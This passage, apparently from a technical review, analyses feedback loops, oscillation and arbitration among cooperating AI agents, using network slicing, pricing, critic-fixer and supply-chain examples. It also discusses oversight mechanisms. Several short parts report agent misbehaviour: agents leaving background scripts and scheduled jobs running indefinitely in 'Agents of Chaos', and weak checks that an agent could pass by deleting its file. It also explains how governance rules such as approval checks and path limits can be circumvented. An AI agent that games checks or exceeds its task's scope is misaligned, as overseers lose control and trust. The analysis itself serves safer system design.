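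The quotas may not explain those shortages. If the latency agent alone had claimed all 51 blocks for the protected slice and the second slice had kept its quota of 18, shrinking both proportionally to fit the cap of 48 would still have left the second slice 48 · 18/69, or about 12.5 blocks. In the researchers' tests, 13 blocks carried at least 17 megabits per second, about twice the second slice's target.

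One possible cause is a simulator fault reported in the paper, in which one phone could lose throughput under uneven quotas because the radio software reached its computing limits. The researchers think this is unlikely in the main experiment because processor use was only about 10 percent, compared with 64 to 71 percent when they observed the fault. However, the 10 percent is an average over several processor cores, while the higher figures are for individual threads, so the comparison doesn't rule out the fault.

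The evidence for a limit cycle is also thin. During the second rise and fall in traffic, the cap swung by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs without an arbiter. Only one run reached the predicted minimum swing of 4 blocks. A swing of 2 blocks is a single step by the energy agent, which might never have reversed it. In two runs, the cap didn't move during the last 150 seconds, although the traffic changed. The average swing was 18.8 blocks over the full run, 8.4 after the first 40 seconds and 2.0 in the second traffic cycle, as expected if the cap were settling.

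The theory may predict a different failure. The latency agent seeks a larger quota when the cap falls, and the energy agent seeks a lower cap when the quota rises. Both responses are decreasing, so their combination is increasing, and a change comes back with the same sign. If the gain is above 1, the quota and the cap may move to their limits and stay there, as the data-centre budget does. According to the proof sketch, a system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, and it can't do so by resting at the unstable balance point. But it could rest at some other point, such as a limit, which the sketch doesn't rule out. The researchers leave the complete proof to an extended version of the paper.

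The second proposition also received little testing. AURA rejected 548 proposals in its five runs, 537 of them for violating the invariant that the quotas must fit under the cap. The other 11 failed the dwell-time check. None failed the deadband check, because the agents' 2-block steps always exceeded its 1-block threshold.

The invariant dominated because the quotas reached the cap. They initially added up to 40 blocks under a cap of 48. The protected slice's quota then rose by 4 and the cap fell by 4, so the total and the cap both settled at 44. After that, the latency agent could not raise a quota and the energy agent could not lower the cap, however long they waited. An arbiter with only this invariant might have produced almost the same result. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang did not test each rule separately, so the experiment can't show how much the dwell time contributed.

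They identify the energy agent's attempts to lower the cap as the main source of these rejections. But that agent made only about 72 decisions per run, or 360 in five runs. If it submitted at most one proposal each time, at least 177 of the 537 rejected proposals came from the latency agent. The latency agent's requests for the protected slice had the highest priority, but AURA compares priorities only between proposals that arrive together, so that priority did not help against the energy agent's earlier cuts, which had already used up the room.

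Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose letting an agent request several changes at once. Starting from the settled values, the latency agent could ask for a quota of 28 and a cap of 46, which together satisfy the invariant. AURA can't yet process such a request.

Fixed quotas without any agents protected the second slice almost as well as AURA and served the protected slice better. The main gain from the arbitrated agents was a cap about 4 blocks lower, a proxy for saved energy. The experiment therefore shows that an arbiter can keep two agents from disturbing the network much, but it doesn't show that the network is better off with the agents.

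### When one agent is much slower

The two agents had equal action periods. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also used simple rules so that they could attribute any instability to the interaction rather than to complicated decision-making. They have not yet tested AURA with a language model, whose speed would create problems for the dwell time.

Suppose a fast agent changes a quota every 10 seconds and a language model proposes a new value for the same quota once an hour. If the arbiter enforces a dwell time of 8 seconds between changes, the model's proposal has an 80 percent chance of arriving too soon and being rejected. The fast agent can retry 5 seconds after a rejection, but the model may not act again for an hour. The arbiter could hold the proposal until the dwell time ends, though the quota might change again before the model's next turn.

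The dwell time would also have to exceed the longest loop delay among the agents that change the quota. If the model takes a minute to answer, the fast agent could change the quota only about once a minute. Giving each agent a different quantity to control avoids this limit. In the 2008 power-management design, for example, the slower controller changes the faster one's target, and only the faster one changes the processor speed.

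Another option is to reserve a resource briefly for one agent. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system for agents that edit the same files. STORM gives each file a version number and rejects an edit if files the agent had read have since changed. It then sends the agent the current file and a list of outdated dependencies, and briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits. A similar reservation would give a slow agent a fair chance to change a quota, but the fast agent couldn't adjust the quota in the meantime.

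Arbitration between the slow and fast tiers needs its own tests. *xTRUCE* (2026) presents an arbiter for xApps, the faster mobile-network programs, including those that use language models. It covers only conflicts between xApps that serve the same operator instruction, not conflicts between an xApp and a slower rApp. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang tested only rApps. Profiling before deployment is also harder when applications act at different speeds, so *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* gives more weight to those that act more often.

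### Requiring a minimum improvement

A fixed dwell time delays urgent changes as well as unnecessary ones. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a threshold based on how much a change would help. The book presents AAM/5C, a conceptual model for company computer systems run largely by agents.

In one of Goujon's examples, an agent mistakes a rush of legitimate visitors for an attack and filters out their traffic. A second agent detects the drop in traffic and releases servers. The filtering agent then lets the visitors back in, and they overload the remaining servers. Goujon expects such a system to oscillate and collapse within minutes if nothing stabilises it.

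The remedy is hysteresis, which here means an agent may reverse its last decision only if this improves its objective by at least a threshold *h*. Goujon draws on a 1999 result by Hespanha and Morse about systems that switch between modes of operation. Switching too quickly can make the system unstable even if every mode is stable. If the modes share a common margin of stability, the system remains stable as long as it stays in each mode long enough on average.

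For one particular kind of supervisor, the threshold produces an average dwell time of

τ = ln(1 + *h*) / (2 · λ · *m*).

Here *m* is the number of regimes and λ is the rate at which the supervisor discounts old performance data. With a 10 percent threshold, 8 regimes and λ = 0.0005 per second, the result is 0.0953/0.008, or about 12 seconds.

Because this is an average, the supervisor can switch several times in quick succession if it then waits longer, which AURA's 8-second rule does not allow. The number of switches in a period of length *t* must stay below *N* + *t*/τ, where *N* is an allowance for bursts. With a 12-second average and an allowance of 3, the supervisor must make fewer than 8 switches in a minute.

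The formula requires a higher threshold for a longer average wait. An average of 5 minutes would require a threshold of about 1,000 percent if the other values stayed the same. Goujon nevertheless suggests 30 seconds to 5 minutes as a starting range for finance, assuming that λ and the number of regimes would differ there.

Nothing shows that a 12-second dwell time is long enough. There is no general formula for the minimum stable dwell time, and Goujon states that the example does not guarantee stability. The result also assumes a specific supervisor and a linear system, and Goujon acknowledges that neither assumption has been shown to hold for AI agents. Goujon reports no measurements, whereas AURA's 8 seconds at least comes from an estimate of the system's actual loop delay.

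The threshold might not stop the back-and-forth switching in the traffic-filter example. Releasing servers when traffic has almost disappeared could save far more than 10 percent of their cost, and letting legitimate visitors in when the filter is blocking them could improve service by far more than 10 percent, so both reversals would pass. A threshold prevents agents from switching over small differences, but each reversal in a large swing can look very worthwhile. AAM/5C also requires the affected agents to agree on highly critical actions, but Goujon doesn't classify the actions in this example as highly critical.

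Too much hysteresis can also cause the oscillation it is meant to prevent, by making the agents react too late. Goujon therefore advises calibrating the threshold so that it is neither too low nor too high.

### Capping each change

A cap on each change limits how far an agent can move a quantity at once. It makes mistakes smaller but doesn't remove the delay behind them. Suppose the buying agent still tries to order the whole shortage every morning, but may deviate from the usual order by at most 20 items. Starting from a shortage of 100, the shelf develops like this:

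| Day | Without a cap | With a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −100 | −100 |
| 7 | +200 | −20 |
| 11 | −400 | +40 |
| 15 | +700 | −40 |
| 20 | −1,400 | +40 |
| 25 | +2,400 | −40 |

With the cap, the stock on the shelf settles into a limit cycle, swinging between 40 items too many and 40 too few every ten days. A cap of 5 would reduce the swing to 10 items either way, but the agent would need about 20 days to make up the original shortage.

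*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) compared small, rule-based updates to a simulation's controls with a language model that set the values itself. The simulation covered 200 days in a care home with 30 residents. The controls were the intensity of social events, the loneliness level at which a resident qualified for home visits, and the probability of a visit. Every 7 days, a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, assessed the loneliest residents. For the rule-based updates, fixed formulas then turned its assessments into changes of at most 0.05 per cycle.

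In another condition, the model chose the values directly from summary figures, within the same overall limits but with no cap on the size of each change. The researchers developed the system on three random starting points, or seeds, and tested it on four others. The table gives average final loneliness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Loneliness |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.717 |
| Fixed policy | 0.674 |
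| Model's diagnosis with a fixed response | 0.680 |
| Model's diagnosis with capped updates | 0.607 |
| Model sets the values | 0.687 |

Loneliness was 11.7 percent lower when formulas with capped updates set the values than when the model set them. Zhong and colleagues attribute this partly to the cap, because the model's values moved back and forth while the formulas' values moved steadily.

Their other results make that explanation doubtful. In a check on two seeds, changing the cap to 0.03 or 0.08 left the outcome the same to three decimal places. The formulas could only increase support, so they could not oscillate whatever the cap. In every run, they lowered the loneliness level required for a visit from 0.6 to 0.4 and raised the probability of a visit from 0.3 to 0.5, the most generous values allowed. The residents may have been less lonely simply because they received more visits.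 A fixed policy with those values from the first day would have tested this, but the researchers' fixed policy used the starting values.

The experiment also had only one controller acting on a simulated population, so it provides no direct evidence about two agents that react to each other.

### Tracking the assumptions behind a decision

An action can pass every check and then become harmful before or after it takes effect. Belter and Głąbowski therefore propose storing each decision as three parts: the action, the assumptions that make it acceptable, and the resources and other programs it depends on. A decision remains valid only while the current state satisfies its assumptions and its dependencies haven't changed too much.

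In one example, an energy controller proposes to switch off a carrier, one of the frequency channels a mobile network uses. It assumes that traffic will stay low, the remaining capacity will suffice and no other program needs the carrier. Another controller then predicts a rise in traffic. The shutdown was valid when the energy controller proposed it, but its assumptions no longer hold.

The arbiter in this design can accept, modify, delay, reject or roll back an action. It chooses based on the controllers' priorities, the possible damage, how easily the action can be reversed and how much time remains. Here it reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off, which saves some energy and keeps the carrier available. If the carrier is already off, the arbiter can switch it back on.

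A language model may not be able to state its assumptions reliably, so Belter and Głąbowski suggest combining rules from the operator, a record of the conditions when the model decided, methods that estimate which inputs mattered, and experience with earlier decisions. If this information is incomplete, their arbiter initially treats a decision as valid only while the relevant recorded conditions stay the same.

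That caution could block many harmless actions. Suppose an agent approves a $10,000 order because an account holds $50,000, and another agent then spends $5,000. A check that the balance is unchanged would reject the order, while a check that the account holds enough money would accept it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares these two kinds of check by testing saved agent proposals against changes that make their conditions false, changes that keep their conditions true, and changes that don't affect their inputs.

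Unnecessary rejections waste more work when an agent has been running for a long time. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that optimistic concurrency control, a database method that checks for conflicts only at the end, discards all of an agent's work after one conflict. *CoAgent* instead lets the language model choose how to repair the conflict.

Checking also takes time. Belter and Głąbowski express the limit as

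time for checks ≤ time allowed for the loop − time to decide − time to carry out the action.

AURA's three checks took negligible time, but applying a new quota took about 0.27 seconds, which is too long for a loop that must finish within 0.2 seconds. Comparing every pair of controllers also takes much more computation as their number grows, since 50 controllers form 1,225 pairs. Belter and Głąbowski propose examining only controllers with shared dependencies and doing slower analysis outside the time-critical path.

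Rollback could create a new feedback loop. If the arbiter switches the carrier back on and the predicted traffic doesn't arrive, the energy controller will detect unused capacity and propose another shutdown. The next forecast could then trigger another rollback. Every decision would be valid when the arbiter accepted it, yet the carrier would keep switching on and off. Belter and Głąbowski's rules for resolving conflicts don't include a minimum wait, or dwell time, between such changes. Adding one would slow the cycle, but it would need an exception for rollbacks that restore urgently needed capacity. Belter and Głąbowski have not tested the design and leave measurements of its delays and effectiveness to future work.

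## Restricting who may call whom and when an exchange must end

An arbiter judges proposed actions one at a time, so it can accept every step of an exchange that never ends. The orchestrator can also limit which agents may call each other, and it can end an exchange that has gone on too long.

### Four ways to connect agents

In a pipeline, each agent passes its result to the next in a fixed order. An acyclic graph is more general because work can branch and rejoin, but no path of calls leads back to an agent that has already run. With parallel workers, each agent handles part of a task alone, and a final step merges the results. A supervisor assigns tasks to workers, reads what they return and decides what happens next. In a free exchange between peers, any agent may write to any other.

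The table compares these structures for five agents by the number of possible call loops in which each agent appears at most once, and by the time one task takes if every turn lasts 20 seconds. The supervisor and peer structures each run for three rounds, and the peers all write at the same time.

| Structure | Possible loops | Time | Single point of failure | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of five | 0 | 100 s | every stage | low, because the order never changes |
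| Four parallel workers and a merge | 0 | 40 s | the merge | low, because workers can't use each other's findings |
| Supervisor with four workers | 4 | 120 s | the supervisor | high, because the supervisor can reassign work |
| Five peers | 84 | 60 s | none | highest, because any agent can ask any other for help |

The peers' 84 loops consist of 10 between two agents, 20 between three, 30 between four and 24 that include all five. If one peer fails, the others can continue, but no agent is responsible for ending the exchange. Agreement isn't a safe signal to stop, because peers may agree by coincidence and disagree again in the next round, as *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out.

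Peers can also deadlock, which happens when agents that claim shared resources at the same time end up waiting for each other in a circle. In *DPBench* (2026), letting the agents exchange one batch of messages before committing did not significantly reduce deadlock.

A supervisor removes the direct loops between workers. The remaining four loops all pass through the supervisor, so one program can count the rounds and compare the results. Going through the supervisor also makes each loop slower, which lowers the largest safe correction. A controller that acts every second can't wait 20 seconds for a supervisor, so it has to run outside this structure, and the supervisor doesn't count its actions.

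These numbers include only calls between agents. Parallel workers that never exchange a message can still react to each other through a shared budget. A loop can also run inside a single agent. Hou and colleagues give an example from the open-source project bisheng, where one function keeps calling a language model as long as the model requests another web search. Each request makes the model's next input longer, and nothing limits the number of searches. A graph of agents would show the whole function as a single box, without the loop.

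### Loops that close between runs

An acyclic graph prevents loops only within a single run. Suppose the shop runs a pipeline every night. One agent reads the day's sales, another sets the next day's prices, and a third publishes them. No agent can call an earlier one, and every run ends after three steps.

The pricing agent raises prices by 0.8 percent for every 1 percent by which sales exceed their normal level, and lowers them in the same way when sales are weak. Customers buy 1.5 percent less for every 1 percent that prices are above normal. After one unusually good Monday, this happens:

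| Day | Sales compared with normal | Price for the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +10% | +8% |
| Tuesday | −12% | −9.6% |
| Wednesday | +14.4% | +11.5% |
| Thursday | −17.3% | −13.8% |

The loop gain is 0.8 · 1.5 = 1.2, so the swings grow. The orchestrator can't remove this loop by forbidding calls, because the agents' connection through the customers would remain. Halving the pricing agent's response would lower the gain to 0.6, and the swings would die out.

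Even this loop becomes an acyclic graph when each day is drawn separately, because Tuesday's sales can't change Monday's price. The same is true of any feedback loop when its steps are drawn over time. To find loops between runs, a team therefore has to check whether one run changes anything that a later run reads.

### A controlled comparison of structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with parallel workers, peers, a supervisor with workers, and a hybrid in which a supervisor's workers could also write to each other. It did not test a fixed pipeline. The tasks came from six collections: web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

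Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task collection, model and structure, with the same prompts and tools and matched computing budgets. For the parallel workers, the merging step only joined the results, without comparing them.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Average turns | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Parallel workers | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
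| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Supervisor with workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column shows that errors grow much more in the structure where no agent checks the results than in those where some agent does. The study's best-known result is that errors grow 17.2-fold without a coordinator (95 percent confidence interval 14.3 to 20.1) and 4.4-fold with one (3.8 to 5.0). But peers have no central coordinator either, and their figure of 7.8 is much closer to the supervisor's.

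The single agent failed at 53.4 percent of the tasks. Dividing the other failure rates in the table by this one gives a factor of 1.18 for parallel workers, 1.01 for the supervisor and 0.98 for peers. Kim and colleagues put this task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 also can't mean that parallel workers failed 17 times as often, because that would put their failure rate above 100 percent.

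It's hard to tell what the larger number, 17.2, measures. Kim and colleagues define it as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the logs. They also count coordination failures directly, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, and find 0 percent for parallel workers, 1.8 percent for the supervisor, 3.2 percent for peers and 12.4 percent for the hybrid. Parallel workers therefore have the highest amplification but no coordination failures by this count. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues attribute the 17.2 to individual mistakes that reach the final result unchecked.

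In the paper's statistical model, the amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on success. This is only weak evidence that the factor doesn't matter, because the paper gives each structure one fixed value for all tasks, which makes the factor's effect hard to separate from the structure's other properties. The success rates for the single agent and the supervisor also need some care, because they match the averages over only four of the six task collections. Over all six, they would be about 45.5 and 43.9 percent.

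*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) reuses the 17.2 and 4.4 figures without repeating the experiment, so it doesn't confirm them. It also derives a limit that makes the 17.2 figure harder to explain. If a result fails whenever at least one of *n* independent workers makes a mistake, it can fail at most *n* times as often as a single worker. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used no more than four agents, so by this limit the figure should be at most 4.

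The results on individual tasks are easier to interpret. In financial analysis, a supervisor raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, because several workers could research different parts of a question at once. In Minecraft planning, a supervisor lowered the rate from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. A single agent completed one task in three steps: looking up a recipe, moving the material and crafting the object. The supervisor assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting needed an agent.

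Adding agents tended to reduce success where a single agent already solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models would exceed 45 percent more often, so a supervisor would help them less.

### Error amplification is not instability

Error amplification compares a group's errors with a single agent's, while loop gain describes a feedback loop, so either can be high while the other is low. Kim and colleagues' parallel workers had the highest error amplification, but their calls formed no loop that could oscillate. Conversely, the data-centre budget grew out of control without any error.

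*From Spark to Fire* (2026) shows how an error can spread without feedback. The researchers planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and measured what share of agents adopted it. In chain-shaped workflows, the share rose step by step as the error moved along the chain.

A supervisor that checks results could stop such an error, but it would miss the swings in the shop's prices. Kim and colleagues could not have observed such swings, because each of their tasks ended with an answer and did not change the next one.

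### Judging an action by the path so far

Limits on who may call whom apply regardless of what has already happened. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that also depend on the agent's path, the sequence of steps it has taken on the current task. Each rule takes the agent's identity, its path, the next proposed action and information shared across all agents, and returns the probability that the action would break the rule.

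One of their example rules applies to high-risk agents. It returns 1 if such an agent proposes an action outside the organisation, such as sending an email, and the agent's path contains no human approval. As written, the rule only checks that an approval appears somewhere in the path, so one approval would permit every later external action in the same task. To prevent this, the rule would have to tie each approval to a particular action.

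Another rule limits the length of a path. Its score rises evenly with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum, so with a maximum of 40 steps, an agent at step 20 has a score of 0.5. A component called the policy engine combines the scores π₁, π₂ and so on from all the rules:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁) · (1 − π₂) · …

If a rule on sensitive data returns 0.4 alongside a score of 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.7. Depending on the combined score, the engine lets the action pass, pauses it, or blocks it and ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can combine into a high one. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give about 0.65, which might block an action that no single rule would have stopped.

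The limit on path length could miss a loop between agents. Suppose a planning agent delegates a question to a research agent, which delegates it back. If every delegation starts a new path, a thousand delegations produce a thousand paths of one or two steps each, far below the limit. Kaptein and colleagues leave open what a sub-agent's path should add to its caller's record. *SARC* (2026), a later framework, links the records of several agents in a tree that preserves which agent did what. A limit on the size of the whole tree would catch the repeated delegation.

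Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, but they describe an implementation by Kyvvu, a company with which some of them are affiliated. The implementation's scores indicate how serious a concern is, though nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations. It also relies on shared information that can be briefly out of date, so it may miss a violation when many agents act at once. This matters most for fast agents, which can take several steps before the information is updated.

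### Contracts on recorded steps

In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) start from a record of each run that lists, for every step, the acting agent, its message or action, the response and the evidence used. A contract is a condition that a program can check on a single step or on the record so far. When a run breaks a contract, the record shows the step where this first happened, and engineers can replay the run from there.

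One of their contracts requires progress. It uses a number Φ for the remaining work, for example

Φ = unfinished subtasks + pending approvals + active retries.

Φ must fall at least once in every window of *w* steps, unless the run ends. This requirement catches deadlocks, in which Φ stays the same, and exchanges in which agents only create more work.

The contract can miss an oscillation, however. Suppose a writing agent repeatedly resolves one comment and a reviewing agent then adds another, so that Φ alternates between 3 and 2. Φ falls at every second step, and the contract never reports a violation.

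A stricter contract would require Φ to reach a new low in every window. If a run starts with Φ = 5, Φ can reach at most five new lows, so with windows of 10 steps the run has to end within 60 steps. However, this rule can raise false alarms. If a debugging agent fixes one fault and then finds six more, it has made progress, but Φ has risen and may not reach a new low for a long time.

Neither Kaptein and colleagues nor Paduraru and colleagues report experiments, so they give no figures on how many endless exchanges each proposal would stop or how many useful ones it would cut short.

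### An exchange of at least nine days

A livelock is hard to catch with such rules because each message can look reasonable. *Agents of Chaos* documents a long exchange that the researchers deliberately set up between two language-model agents. In an earlier incident, two agents seemed to be stuck in a loop, and their owner shut one of them down, but a user had been keeping the conversation going by stepping in every few messages.

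The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop, mostly with agents called Ash and Flux, which both used the model Kimi K2.5:

1. They asked Ash to check its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes and stopped.
2. They asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
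3. They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux treated its own messages as coming from a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
4. They told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

The fourth attempt shows that agents may keep following an open-ended instruction for as long as they are allowed to. It is much weaker evidence that they fall into loops on their own, because replies that always include a question always invite another reply. It is also debatable whether this was a livelock, since the agents made some progress by designing a protocol for coordinating their work, although nobody had asked for the project.

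The exchange used about 6,700 tokens a day, so at $10 per million tokens, all nine days would have cost 60 cents. An alarm for high spending would probably have missed it, but a limit on the number of messages or an end date for the conversation would have caught it.

### A critic and a fixer

Suppose one agent, the critic, looks for problems with a website, and another, the fixer, changes the site's settings to solve them. The site waits 10 seconds for a slow database before it gives up. The critic reports that some requests fail, so the fixer raises the limit to 60 seconds. The critic then reports that visitors wait too long when the database is down, so the fixer lowers the limit back to 10 seconds.

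Each agent makes three model calls per turn. The team has set a limit of 10 calls, which applies to each turn separately.

| Fix | Waiting limit | Calls in this turn, critic and fixer | Calls by the group so far | Has this setting occurred before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 s | none | 0 | no |
| 1 | 60 s | 3 and 3 | 6 | no |
| 2 | 10 s | 3 and 3 | 12 | yes, at the start |
| 3 | 60 s | 3 and 3 | 18 | yes, after fix 1 |
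| 10 | 10 s | 3 and 3 | 60 | yes, several times |

The limit of 10 calls never takes effect, because the count resets every turn. A limit on each agent's calls over the whole task would stop this pair eventually, but it wouldn't help if the orchestrator created a new fixer for every complaint.

A budget of 60 calls for the whole group stops the exchange after ten fixes. Comparing settings detects the problem after the second fix, but only if the orchestrator compares each new setting with all earlier ones. If it compared each setting only with the previous one, it would find a change every time and conclude that the agents were making progress.

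The team also has to choose what to compare. Comparing complete logs would never find a repetition, because every entry has a new time and the critic may word the same complaint differently. Comparing only the waiting limit could raise false alarms if other conditions had changed. For example, a data centre may correctly return to 1,000 servers every night. The orchestrator should therefore treat a repeated setting as suspicious only if nothing relevant outside the exchange has changed.

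Two deterministic programs that return to an earlier state will loop forever, provided the state includes everything that affects their actions. Language models are partly random, so they may still escape the loop. If the critic has a 5 percent chance of accepting the setting in each round, the exchange lasts 20 rounds on average and has a 36 percent chance of still running after 20. A repeated state is therefore a good reason to change the exchange, for example by giving the fixer both complaints at once so that it looks for a waiting limit between the two extremes.

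### One budget for the whole group

A shared budget is a cruder test, but it also stops exchanges that never repeat, such as the runaway in the data centre. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that the budget must be shared in one kind of system. The stages of this system form an acyclic graph, and each has a limited number of attempts. However, a failed check can send work back to a stage that has already finished, and each such repair restores the attempts of the affected stages.

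If every stage has its own repair budget, two stages can keep repairing each other forever, and neither budget ever runs out. If the whole graph shares a budget of *R* repairs, the total number of attempts is at most

(*R* + 1) · (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + …),

where *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the attempts allowed at each stage. Three stages with three attempts each can make 9 attempts without repairs and 27 with a budget of two. An operator can therefore calculate the worst case before starting the run. The formula covers attempts within one run and sets no limit on how often someone starts a new run.

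An exchange should normally end because the work is finished, with a budget only as a last resort. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, an agent's work counts as finished only when a separate check, which the agent can't change, accepts it. The checks therefore have to be reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their software's catalogue that accepted work when the thing they were supposed to examine was missing, so an agent could have passed by deleting its file.

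The repaired checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but they wrongly accepted 23.3 percent of results with new kinds of damage. The good score on the first set mainly showed that the repairs fitted those tests.

### Limits in agent frameworks

Common frameworks for building agents already include limits. Hou and colleagues list LangChain's `max_iterations`, CrewAI's `max_iter`, LangGraph's `recursion_limit` and `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK. AutoGen lets developers define termination conditions. These settings don't help if a developer omits them, chooses an ineffective value or applies them to something other than the feedback path. In the bisheng example, a limit on agent turns would not limit the searches within one turn.

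Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a similar gap in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which limits how many times an agent may call functions in response to one request. This limit would not stop the exchange between the critic and the fixer, because each new complaint is a new request.

The right turn limit depends on the task and the system's structure, so a team should set it explicitly rather than rely on a framework's default. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a supervisor with workers took 27.7. A limit of 20 turns for the whole system would be well above the single agent's average but would cut off an average run under the supervisor. A team can record how many turns successful runs take and set the limit somewhat above the longest.

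### What a hard stop leaves unfinished

A limit can stop the agents in the middle of their work. In the website example, the final setting depends on when the calls run out. A budget of 60 calls leaves the waiting limit at 10 seconds, and a budget of 54 leaves it at 60 seconds. Neither setting solves both problems, and the agents have no calls left to report this.

Actions outside the software are harder to deal with. A buying agent may have ordered 100 kettles before the pricing agent could announce the sale that was supposed to clear them. Background processes can also keep running after the exchange ends. In *Agents of Chaos*, Flux created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash, so limiting only the conversation would have left the job running.

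The orchestrator also needs a rule for what to do after a limit stops a run. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, reports an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. If the orchestrator restarts the run after every error, the turn count resets to zero and the loop continues.

Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget so that a stopped run can still leave a written handover. With a budget of 60 calls, the critic and the fixer might have to stop after 54, leaving six for restoring an agreed setting, cancelling background jobs and listing the unresolved complaints. An ordinary program can restore the setting and cancel known jobs without a language model, even if the agents have used the whole budget.

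In *POIROT* (2026), agents investigate what caused a failure in their group. Each agent may make eight model calls, after which the orchestrator tells it to vote on the cause immediately if it hasn't already. A group of 12 agents can therefore make 96 calls before the forced votes, and every investigation produces a result. Forcing a decision is suitable here because a vote changes nothing outside the system. An agent that had to place an order or change a price at the end of its budget might act on an unfinished analysis, so for such actions it is safer to stop without a decision and notify a person.

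## Testing the agents together

A team can find out how its agents will behave in a shared system by running them together in a test environment. An arbiter or a call limit can contain a loop, but it doesn't provide this information. The test environment has to include every part of the loop. For example, if the shop tests its pricing agent on recorded sales, the recorded customers buy the same amount whatever price the agent sets, so the test needs simulated customers who react to the price.

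### A protocol for the joint test

1. Run each agent alone, with the quantities that the other agents would control fixed at their usual values.
2. Run all the agents together under the same load.
3. Let the system settle, then apply one disturbance, such as removing 100 items from the shelf. Wait for several loop delays and apply the same disturbance again.
4. Repeat the test with a shorter and a longer loop delay, and separately with a shorter and a longer action period.
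5. Repeat every run many times with identical settings, because language models respond differently each time.

Swings that appear in step 2 but not in step 1 come from the interaction. This conclusion is weaker if one agent never ran alone, as in the AURA test.

More runs make a test more likely to reveal rare faults. If a loop becomes unstable in one run out of ten, a test of five runs has a 59 percent chance of missing the fault, and a test of 30 runs has a 4 percent chance.

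| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swing after settling | highest minus lowest value, leaving out the time just after the start or a disturbance | a quantity that has run to its limit and stays there |
| Time to settle | time from the disturbance until the value stays inside a chosen band | swings smaller than the band |
| Recurrence | swing after the second disturbance divided by swing after the first | swings that need no disturbance |
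| Order-variance ratio | variance of the orders a stage sends divided by variance of the orders it receives | whether the swings ever die out |

A recurrence near 1 means the system reacts the same way each time. A much lower value suggests that the first swing was partly a start-up effect.

The last measure applies to supply chains, where each stage orders from the next. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a retailer orders 6, 8, 10 and 8 cases in four weeks, the variance is 2. If its wholesaler then orders 4, 8, 12 and 8, the variance is 8, four times the retailer's, so the ratio is 4. A ratio above 1 means that the stage amplifies the swings in the orders it receives.

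Even a clear swing doesn't reveal its own cause. Feedback may arrive too late, the agents' goals may conflict, or a single agent may simply decide badly. Each explanation needs its own comparison:

| Suspected cause | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | the loop delay | agents, goals, information |
| Conflicting goals | reward every agent for the group's result, or let one agent make all the decisions | model, delays |
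| Poor decisions | replace the model with a simple rule that is known to work | goals, delays |

### How the beer game amplifies orders

The beer game is a classroom simulation from the 1960s with four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. The players can't communicate, and only the retailer knows how much beer customers want.

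Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models. According to the models' instructions, an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the delivery takes two more, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each agent therefore decides at least twice more before its order arrives, like the shop's buying agent that checks the shelf every morning. An appendix gives the lead times as "2-2-2", so the actual delay may have differed from the instructions.

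Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 from then on. Suppose the retailer responds by ordering 8 cases for the new demand and 4 more to refill the shelf. The wholesaler then sees orders triple, although customers only doubled theirs, and may exaggerate the change again. Players who forget about the beer already on its way make this worse by repeating the extra order.

Some amplification occurs even if the players don't forget it. Long and colleagues analyse a rule that keeps the beer in stock and on its way, minus unfilled orders, at θ times the forecast weekly demand. A common choice for θ is the lead time in weeks plus one. The forecast gives a weight of λ to the latest order and the rest to the previous forecast. If customer demand varies randomly from week to week, the first stage has an order-variance ratio of

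Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

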